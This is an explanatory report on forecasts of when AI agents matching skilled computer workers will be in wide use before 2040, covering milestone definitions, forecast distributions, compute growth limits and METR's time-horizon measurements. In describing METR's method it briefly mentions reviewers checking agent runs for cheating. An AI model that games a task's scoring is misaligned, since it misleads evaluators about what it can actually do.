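# When AI agents that match skilled workers will be in wide use, and the evidence for a date before 2040

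## What is being forecast, and what a date forecast says

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can work for minutes or hours on an instruction such as "reconcile this month's accounts". Software companies already rely on agents to write code, and the leading AI developers are trying to build agents that could do most of what skilled people do at a computer. Researchers, forecasting platforms and the developers have published forecasts of when such agents will exist, with dates ranging from the next year or two into the next century.

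Some of this spread comes from real disagreement about the technology. Much of the rest arises because forecasters date different events or report different features of the same forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that clearer definitions would remove part of the dispute, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

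### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a large language model, a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, by reinforcing correct solutions, to work through problems. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, describes how developers add a memory and access to tools, together called scaffolding. The tools might include a web browser, a spreadsheet and a program that runs code.

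A person gives the model a goal, and the model produces a plan. The agent uses a tool to take the first action and stores the outcome in memory, and the model revises the plan based on that outcome. The loop of acting and revising continues until the agent reaches the goal or the goal turns out to be unreachable. To do the monthly accounts, the agent would export the ledger, compare it with the bank statement, find a difference, search the invoices for the cause, correct the entry and compare again.

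Long tasks are hard because errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single failure ruins the job, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A twenty-step job succeeds about 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and about 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. 80,000 Hours uses this arithmetic to explain why agents tend to be useless at a kind of task until a modest gain in reliability suddenly makes them useful. The formula somewhat underestimates the chance of success, because an agent that checks its results can fix some of its mistakes.

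### What "matches a skilled worker" could mean

The phrase leaves open which worker, how much of the job, and at what price.

A forecast date depends on which workers the agent must match. Google DeepMind published a scale for rating AI in 2023. According to a summary by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, the scale has five levels. AI at the lowest level matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and AI at the highest outperforms every skilled person. An agent that matches the median practitioner would be well below the top level, so a forecast for that agent does not apply to one that outperforms everyone.

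How much of the job an agent must cover matters at least as much. 80,000 Hours points out that most office jobs combine clearly defined tasks that take a couple of hours with projects that last for weeks or years, coordination with colleagues, and problems that nobody has yet properly defined. An agent could therefore beat a professional at every task in a sample and still be unable to do the professional's job.

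A *worker-level agent* is an agent that can do most of what a skilled person does in a computer-based job, at comparable quality and cost. It has to match a competent practitioner, not the best in the field. The definition excludes physical work.

### Capability, cost and wide use

Forecasts often merge three events that may be years apart: agents can do the work in a test, they can do it at a competitive cost, and they are in wide use.

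A developer can get better results from a model by paying for it to compute for longer. 80,000 Hours estimates that a user could pay 100,000 times the normal price today for abilities that would otherwise arrive two years later. An agent's first success in a test may therefore come at a price that no employer would pay for routine work. The price at which an agent is worth using also depends on the occupation. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the top professionals in fields such as law often cost clients more than $1,000 an hour. An agent that cost $200 an hour would be much cheaper than those professionals but too expensive for a firm that needs a bookkeeper.

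*Wide deployment* means routine use of such agents for a large share of the work they can do, across many firms and occupations. Employers have to give agents access to their systems, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and reorganise work around the agents. The resulting deployment lag lasted decades for factory electrification and could be far shorter for software. The lag can also begin inside the developer's company, which may hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons.

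Sarma and colleagues use slightly different stages: when a capability first exists, when it is integrated into widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. They have no separate stage for cost, and their last stage comes after wide use. In their example, which works under either division, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

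### The milestones that forecasters name

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, but forecasters use different thresholds. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 80,000 Hours requires almost all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, requires a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These definitions cover capability but not price or adoption, so a date for AGI is at most a date for the first event.

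*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) and *full automation of labour* (FAOL) are milestones used in a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL is the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both milestones require machines to be cheaper than human workers but not to be in wide use, since both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

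The survey's definitions are easy to get wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. In one chapter they also define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by an older and lower standard, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical human. Language models drafted most of their text, and researchers then checked it. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, yet the survey's median date for FAOL was about seventy years later than its median date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

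The AI Futures Project defines its *automated coder* milestone as the point at which a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Some engineers may still be doing useful work at that point, because the definition requires only that losing them all would hurt the company less than losing the AI. The milestone implies that the AI is capable, competitive in cost and in real use, but only in one occupation and at the kind of firm most eager to adopt it.

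A *drop-in remote worker* is an AI system that an employer could assign to a job as if it were a new colleague working from home. It is the milestone closest to a worker-level agent. The term also implies a guess about the third event, because a system that fits into existing teams and software without reorganisation should have a short deployment lag. Forecasters often frame the idea as the question of when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the discussion of his essay *Broad timelines* (2026), objects that the answer depends on the last 1%, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

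HLMI and FAOL cover surgery and house wiring as well as desk work, so worker-level agents should arrive before either. The automated coder covers only one occupation, in which agents are already strong, so it will probably arrive before agents that can handle most computer-based jobs.

### How to read a date

A forecast such as "2045" normally comes from a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over the possible years and "never". Forecasters summarise this distribution in several ways. The *median date* is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. The *most likely year*, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. The *probability by a fixed year* is the sum of the probabilities for all earlier years.

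Two invented forecasts show how far these summaries can diverge.

| Period | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | under 1% | 3% |
| 2030–2034 | 1% | 13% |
| 2035–2039 | 9% | 17% |
| 2040–2044 | 35% | 16% |
| 2045–2049 | 40% | 11% |
| 2050–2059 | 15% | 15% |
| 2060 or later, or never | under 1% | 25% |
| Chance before 2040 | 10% | 33% |
| Most likely year | 2045 | 2037 |
| Median date | 2045 | 2045 |

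A newspaper would report both forecasts as "2045", but the narrow one gives a date before 2040 only a small chance, while the broad one gives it a one-in-three chance. In the broad forecast, the most likely year is also eight years before the median. The event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed indefinitely, so the distribution has a long right tail, which pulls the median later without moving the peak.

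Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. Ord reproduces an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project of when AI will be as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for AI that transforms civilisation was 2038, and his middle 80% ran from 3 to 100 years away.

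Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median has led to inaccurate news reports. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the group's most likely year was close to 2027, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By January 2026, his median had moved to the end of 2030. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers that overstated the change by comparing the old most likely year with new medians or model outputs.

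The same post shows how a small change in probability can move a median a long way. In 2018 Kokotajlo had put 30% on human-machine parity by 2040, which the group reads as a median of roughly 2070. Early in 2020 he put 40% on HLMI by 2040, which it reads as a median of roughly 2050. A difference of ten percentage points at 2040 corresponds to twenty years in the median because the far end of the distribution is so flat. For someone asking about 2040, a stated probability by that year is therefore more useful than one inferred from a median.

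The date a survey produces depends on how it words the question and combines the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents in which years HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asked the other half how likely it would be after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Researchers then have to turn each person's few answers into a curve and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement.

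### Forecasts with a condition attached

A *conditional forecast* holds only if a stated condition is met. For example, an 80,000 Hours author estimates that, "absent a major pause", there is a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance of a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and a 30% chance of anything else. He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

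The 70% for a date before 2036 assumes no major pause, so it is not the overall probability. Suppose a reader accepts that figure but thinks a major pause is 25% likely and would cut the chance to 20%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 58%. The 25% and 20% are invented, but any reader who expects a pause to cause delay must lower the 70% in a similar way.

The conditions attached to forecasts vary in strength and are easy to overlook. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question had no such instruction, which is one possible reason for the gap between the two. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave dates assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption excludes voluntary delays, new regulation and a formal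 pause, so the dates will tend to be earlier than the group actually expects.

### Why 2040

The year 2040 is a little over thirteen years away, though it has no technical significance. It is close enough for decisions made now to affect it, and far enough away for most of the proposed routes to worker-level agents to have succeeded or visibly stalled. The United States will hold three presidential elections before then. An 18-year-old who starts a degree in 2026 will be about 32, with most of a working life ahead. Ord lists projects that take years to produce results, such as a doctorate, a major career change or founding a new research field. Whether such a project is worth starting depends partly on what happens in the 2030s. Governments also need to plan ahead, because the wage insurance and training schemes that Tawil recommends need to be designed and piloted before large numbers of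 workers depend on them.

Forecasters also ask about 2040 directly, so readers do not have to infer a probability from a median date. Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) has been open on the forecasting platform Metaculus for almost ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, has asked its members about AI's scientific achievements and its effects on society by 2040. But parity is a capability, so a high probability of it before 2040 does not establish how many employers will be using such systems by then.

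### The kinds of evidence

Growth in computing power indicates how quickly the main input to AI is expanding. Controlled measurements and tests on paid work show what agents can do now, and models of AI-assisted research estimate how much AI could speed up its own development. Revenue and adoption figures are evidence about deployment. Surveys and forecasting platforms pool people's judgements, and the record of past forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust those judgements. Sarma and colleagues observe that most forecasting methods forecast capability and few forecast deployment, so a date for wide use usually needs a separate estimate of the lag between the two.

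## How fast computing power for AI grows, and when that growth is expected to slow

Computing power, or *compute*, is the input to AI that outsiders can measure best. Its unit is the FLOP, an arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A model's *training compute* is the number of FLOP its developer uses to train it. Companies order chips and plan data centres years ahead, so analysts can estimate fairly well how much compute developers will have in 2028, but it is harder to predict what agents will be able to do with it.

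### From compute to capability

A *scaling law* is an observed regularity linking the compute spent on training to the performance of the resulting model. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is the model's average error when it predicts text. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants fitted to data. If b is 0.05, ten times more compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 11%. Steady progress therefore needs compute to keep multiplying. If compute grew by the same amount each year instead, progress would slow even though the total kept rising.

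A lower loss does not translate directly into useful work, so forecasters also compare compute with test results. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI built a model that could solve simple programming problems, then trained an improved version with 100,000 times more compute. As compute increased, the model solved steadily harder problems, none of which were in its training data.

Extrapolation works only where there is already a trend to extend. *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that once results on a task start to improve with scale, they tend to keep improving predictably. It also warns that scaling trends cannot predict when general intelligence will arrive. Some tasks show no improvement yet, and nobody knows how much compute the hardest ones need. The same caution applies to agents that match skilled workers,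 because existing tests cover only part of a skilled job.

New training methods can also change how fast AI improves. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering. The best score on Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests into one scale, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Part of that gain will be hard to repeat. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses more than half, so its compute can now grow only about as fast as total training compute.

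### Training compute and effective compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run with an Epoch AI estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's older *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of 4–5x a year, so the pace has hardly changed.

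Developers achieved this growth mainly by running more chips at once, and also by using better chips and training for longer. Training time is close to its limit. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year, and calculates that runs of more than nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor that started later with newer chips and methods could overtake them. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027. If they then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

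The other source of progress is *algorithmic efficiency*, or how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. 80,000 Hours uses a tenfold reduction every two years, or roughly 3x a year, but estimates vary widely. An older Epoch estimate attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to increases in scale. If efficiency supplied the remaining third, it grew by only about 2x a year.

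At the other extreme, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Matching a model is easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's answers. The estimate also leaves out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, though its author expects this omission to make the figure too low.

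*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. 80,000 Hours multiplies 4x annual growth in training compute by a 3x annual gain in efficiency to get 12x a year. Using Epoch's 5x for compute growth would give 15x, or 10x with the lower efficiency estimate. The 60x figure does not apply here because it describes followers. Effective compute grew about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. 80,000 Hours expects another increase of that size by about 2028 if the trends hold.

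Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. Slower growth in compute would therefore also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency.

### The first dates derived from compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used these quantities to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In her method, known as *biological anchors*, she first estimated the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using several comparisons with biology. A low anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which were for training a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity.

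Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median estimate was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she decided that AI able to automate AI research would meet her definition.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a compute-centric model in 2023. He kept the idea of a compute requirement and added an economic feedback loop in which investment and progress speed up as AI takes over more cognitive tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. In the model's central runs, cognitive work was fully automated in the early 2040s.

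Several inputs to Cotra's forecast are now out of date. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, but an efficiency gain of 3x a year halves it in under eight months. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the compute of her brain-lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, so the anchor was a poor guide to how much is needed. Forecasters can also now measure agents directly instead of comparing them with brains. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models have moved to the 2030s.

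### Money

Training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and it cannot do so indefinitely. Epoch's *AI in 2030* estimated that the installed capacity of leading AI chips was growing 2.3x a year and that a single large training run used about 2.5% of it. If the compute used per run grows 4–5x a year and capacity keeps growing at 2.3x, one run would need all the world's capacity within five to seven years.

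The leading developers also have room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, growing 4x a year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. The article concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI were greatly speeding up economic growth.

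For now, money to buy more computing power is available. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Lenders have also funded construction well ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at under $9 billion a year. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for chips, and the supplier Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion but demanded 8.5% on the unprotected part.

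The article's inference that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit is reasonable for the next year or two. The article is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because the loans depended on guarantees from much larger companies, and even those companies could not guarantee trillions of dollars. Nvidia's chief executive estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. If demand reaches the level that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030, the total cost could approach $7 trillion.

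### Chips and the machines that make them

More money cannot quickly raise chip production beyond what existing equipment can make. 80,000 Hours regards this as a more serious limit than finance. Output of the leading AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes them, switched capacity to them that it had used mostly for mobile phone chips. AI chips now take about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. One more doubling would use all of it, after which output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

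Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones. Even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, total compute would grow by 56% a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five.

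Much depends on the 20% figure, but the evidence for it is thin. It follows remarks by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel and agrees with a forecast by the AI Futures Project, and 80,000 Hours presents it only as a possibility. Sales data are not yet enough to confirm it or rule it out. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

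### Electricity and data

80,000 Hours calculates that AI will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if AI chip sales stay at their current level. Ten times as many chips would need 40%, which would require building many new power plants, and regulatory delays and shortages of skilled labour could slow that construction. Price is less of an obstacle because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model, so AI companies could pay two or three times the current rate.

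Power supply has not yet stopped data centres from growing. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity can grow faster than power capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so that no one grid has to supply all the power.

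Text written by people is running short. *AI in 2030* estimates the public stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and projects that training runs could use all of it before 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the shortage will come sooner than older rules of thumb implied. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token and may need about 240 tokens of text per parameter, compared with the 20 that researchers used to recommend. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, which is within Epoch's estimated range for the entire public stock. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text up to about five times with little loss.

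Developers can also generate data. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the next model on the correct solutions. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human data into trillions of tokens this way. The technique works best where a program can verify the answer quickly, as in mathematics and coding. Much office work can't be checked this way, so a shortage of data may limit agents that match skilled workers more than it limits the growth of training compute.

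### Construction time

Large projects take longer to build, and investors want to see returns on one before they fund the next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long projects of different sizes take to go from planning to use.

| What the developer has to arrange | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
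| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. At the growth rate of the time, a developer would have had a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but the longer lead times delay that to about 2035. This forecast is less optimistic than *AI in 2030*, which found no single compelling obstacle to training models with 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading systems by the end of the decade. The two are partly compatible, because a developer can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two after growth in its total stock slows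 by giving training a bigger share.

Developers' spending does not yet show the predicted slowdown. The lead-time estimate started from growth of about 2.2x a year in OpenAI's compute spending, and OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would triple that spending in 2026. Companies also sometimes build data centres faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first large one in 122 days. Epoch acknowledges that the effect of lead times could be about half as large as its central estimate. But most of the predicted delay comes from chip factories, and developers are not yet at the scale where they would need to finance new ones.

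### A projection to the end of 2039

These figures allow a rough projection of the world's total AI compute. Suppose that it triples each year until the end of 2028, close to its recent growth, and then grows by 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56x a year as lithography becomes the limit. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2039 it grows by

3² × 1.56¹¹ ≈ 9 × 133 ≈ 1,200.

If computing power tripled in all thirteen years, it would grow by a factor of 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. The slower path ends at 1,200-fold growth, less than a thousandth of that. The gap looks less severe when measured in time. Uninterrupted tripling would reach 1,200-fold growth in mid-2033, so the limits delay that level by about six and a half years.

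| Assumed growth in total compute | Growth from end of 2026 to end of 2039 |
|---|---|
| 3x a year throughout | 1.6 million-fold |
| 3x to the end of 2028, then 1.56x | 1,200-fold |
| 2.5x to the end of 2028, then 1.56x | 830-fold |
| 3x to the end of 2030, then 1.56x | 4,400-fold |
| 3x to the end of 2028, then 1.79x | 5,400-fold |

In the last row, growth in chip production is still 20%, but chips improve by 49% a year, the rate at which their performance per dollar has risen since 2023. That rate may be too high, because performance per dollar also rises when chips get cheaper without becoming more powerful.

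Even the 1,200-fold path leaves room for large gains. If training keeps its share of total compute and algorithms become 250 times more efficient over the thirteen years, or about 1.5x a year, effective compute would repeat its 300,000-fold rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That yearly rate is below even the low estimate of recent algorithmic progress. But the rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took only four years, and a second rise of the same size may not bring an equal gain in usefulness. Slower growth in compute would also tend to slow the increase in the length of tasks that agents can complete.

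Wide deployment also needs compute, because every working agent occupies chips. Supply is currently tight. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% during the year. But in October 2026 it argued that the current buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. With hundreds of times more compute by 2039, a shortage of chips is unlikely to keep capable agents out of use.

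### Whether the chance of AGI peaks before 2032

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, argues that developers are most likely to reach a new capability while their two inputs, compute and researchers, are growing fastest, because each year then brings a larger advance. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the field will eventually run short of talented people to keep hiring at that pace.

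Todd expects compute to grow more slowly after 2028, and the research workforce to grow more slowly in the early 2030s. If both slowed dramatically, two years' worth of progress could take five to seven years. He infers that the yearly chance of reaching AGI is highest before about 2028–2032 and falls substantially afterwards, unless AI can do enough of the research itself by then.

Todd follows this reasoning in giving a 40% chance to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium scenario that succeeds before 2036, and 30% to everything else, assuming no major pause. In the medium scenario, developers come close before growth slows and succeed a few years later. The last 30% includes a long scenario in which AI masters well-defined tasks but cannot handle ill-defined projects lasting months, and the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

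On Todd's own figures, the chance of such AI arriving in a given year falls only somewhat after 2030 if it has not arrived by then, which is a smaller decline than the argument suggests. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, it accounts for about 12 percentage points a year, and the medium scenario for 5 points a year. But if 2030 comes without such AI, the fast scenario has failed, and half of the remaining 60% falls in the next six years. That is a chance of about 11% a year, compared with about 15% a year before 2030.

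High revenue could reduce the slowdown further. Todd puts the revenue of leading AI companies at around $100 billion a year and notes that it has more than tripled annually. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on capital investment over the last five years, so customers with even a tenth of that revenue could pay for a much larger expansion. New factories would take four or five years to build, so orders placed in 2029 would yield chips around 2034, too late to prevent a slowdown but early enough to add computing power before 2040. This revenue also depends on agents doing more work, so if their abilities stop improving, the money for expansion will stop growing. A war over Taiwan or a financial crisis could interrupt the expansion sooner.

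Todd thinks most of the obstacles he lists can eventually be overcome, but they could delay AGI until the late 2030s. Limits on chips, power and finance are therefore mainly reasons to expect AGI later but still before 2040. A date after 2040 becomes much more likely if skilled work requires abilities that extra compute does not supply. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about twenty years, or around 2045, for the full automation of remote work.

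## The length of tasks AI agents can complete, projected forward

Computing power is only an input, so a forecast also needs a measure of what agents can do with it. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin quotes that judgment in *Against the METR graph* and disagrees, arguing that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Much of the dispute is about how METR measures the time horizon.

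### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original test, which combines two existing collections of tasks with 66 new, shorter ones. The tasks take humans between one second and 16 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

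*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the influence of a few very slow ones. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

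METR then connects an AI model to its scaffolding and runs the agent six times on each task. After reviewers have checked suspicious runs for cheating, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

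A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's day, because METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project could do in that time. A long task must also be a single piece of work. Debugging a complex system can be one long task because each repair exposes another fault, but a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated.

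### From four minutes to about seventeen hours

Most of the 50% horizons in the table are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last is from *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), which analysed METR's data in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
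| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 hours |

METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks are too easy to show where models with horizons that long start to fail. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Malo and colleagues measure the trend from 2023 and estimate 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, compared with about 7 for 129 days and about 17 for 89 days.

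On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of curve fitting that limits extreme shapes. The correction, which came after the 89-day estimate, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. But a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 129-day rate. The choice of tasks has a bigger effect. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and about 3 hours on the enlarged set.

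Whether the faster pace will last depends on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about 10x a year and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. 80,000 Hours says that has already happened.

METR's series stops too early to show whether growth has slowed, but Epoch AI's capability index provides a rough check. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the index's recent rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. The check is not independent, because the rule comes from the models METR had already measured, but it suggests that growth had not slowed sharply by September 2026.

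On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

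### How much reliability matters

Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of long tasks in which errors compound by the minute instead of by the step. An agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work, so its chance of success is

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is again the 50% horizon, and it acts as a half-life, so an agent completes a task of length 2h a quarter of the time. It succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks no longer than 0.32h, and at least 99% of the time on tasks no longer than 0.0145h. A 16-hour horizon at 50% therefore implies a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

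As the required success rate rises above 50%, measured time horizons at first shrink faster than Ord's model predicts. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, from which Ord's model gives an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours, but METR's fitted figure is 3.1 hours. A logistic curve through both METR figures has k ≈ 0.8 and gives a 99% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, compared with 15 minutes in Ord's model. Both 99% figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

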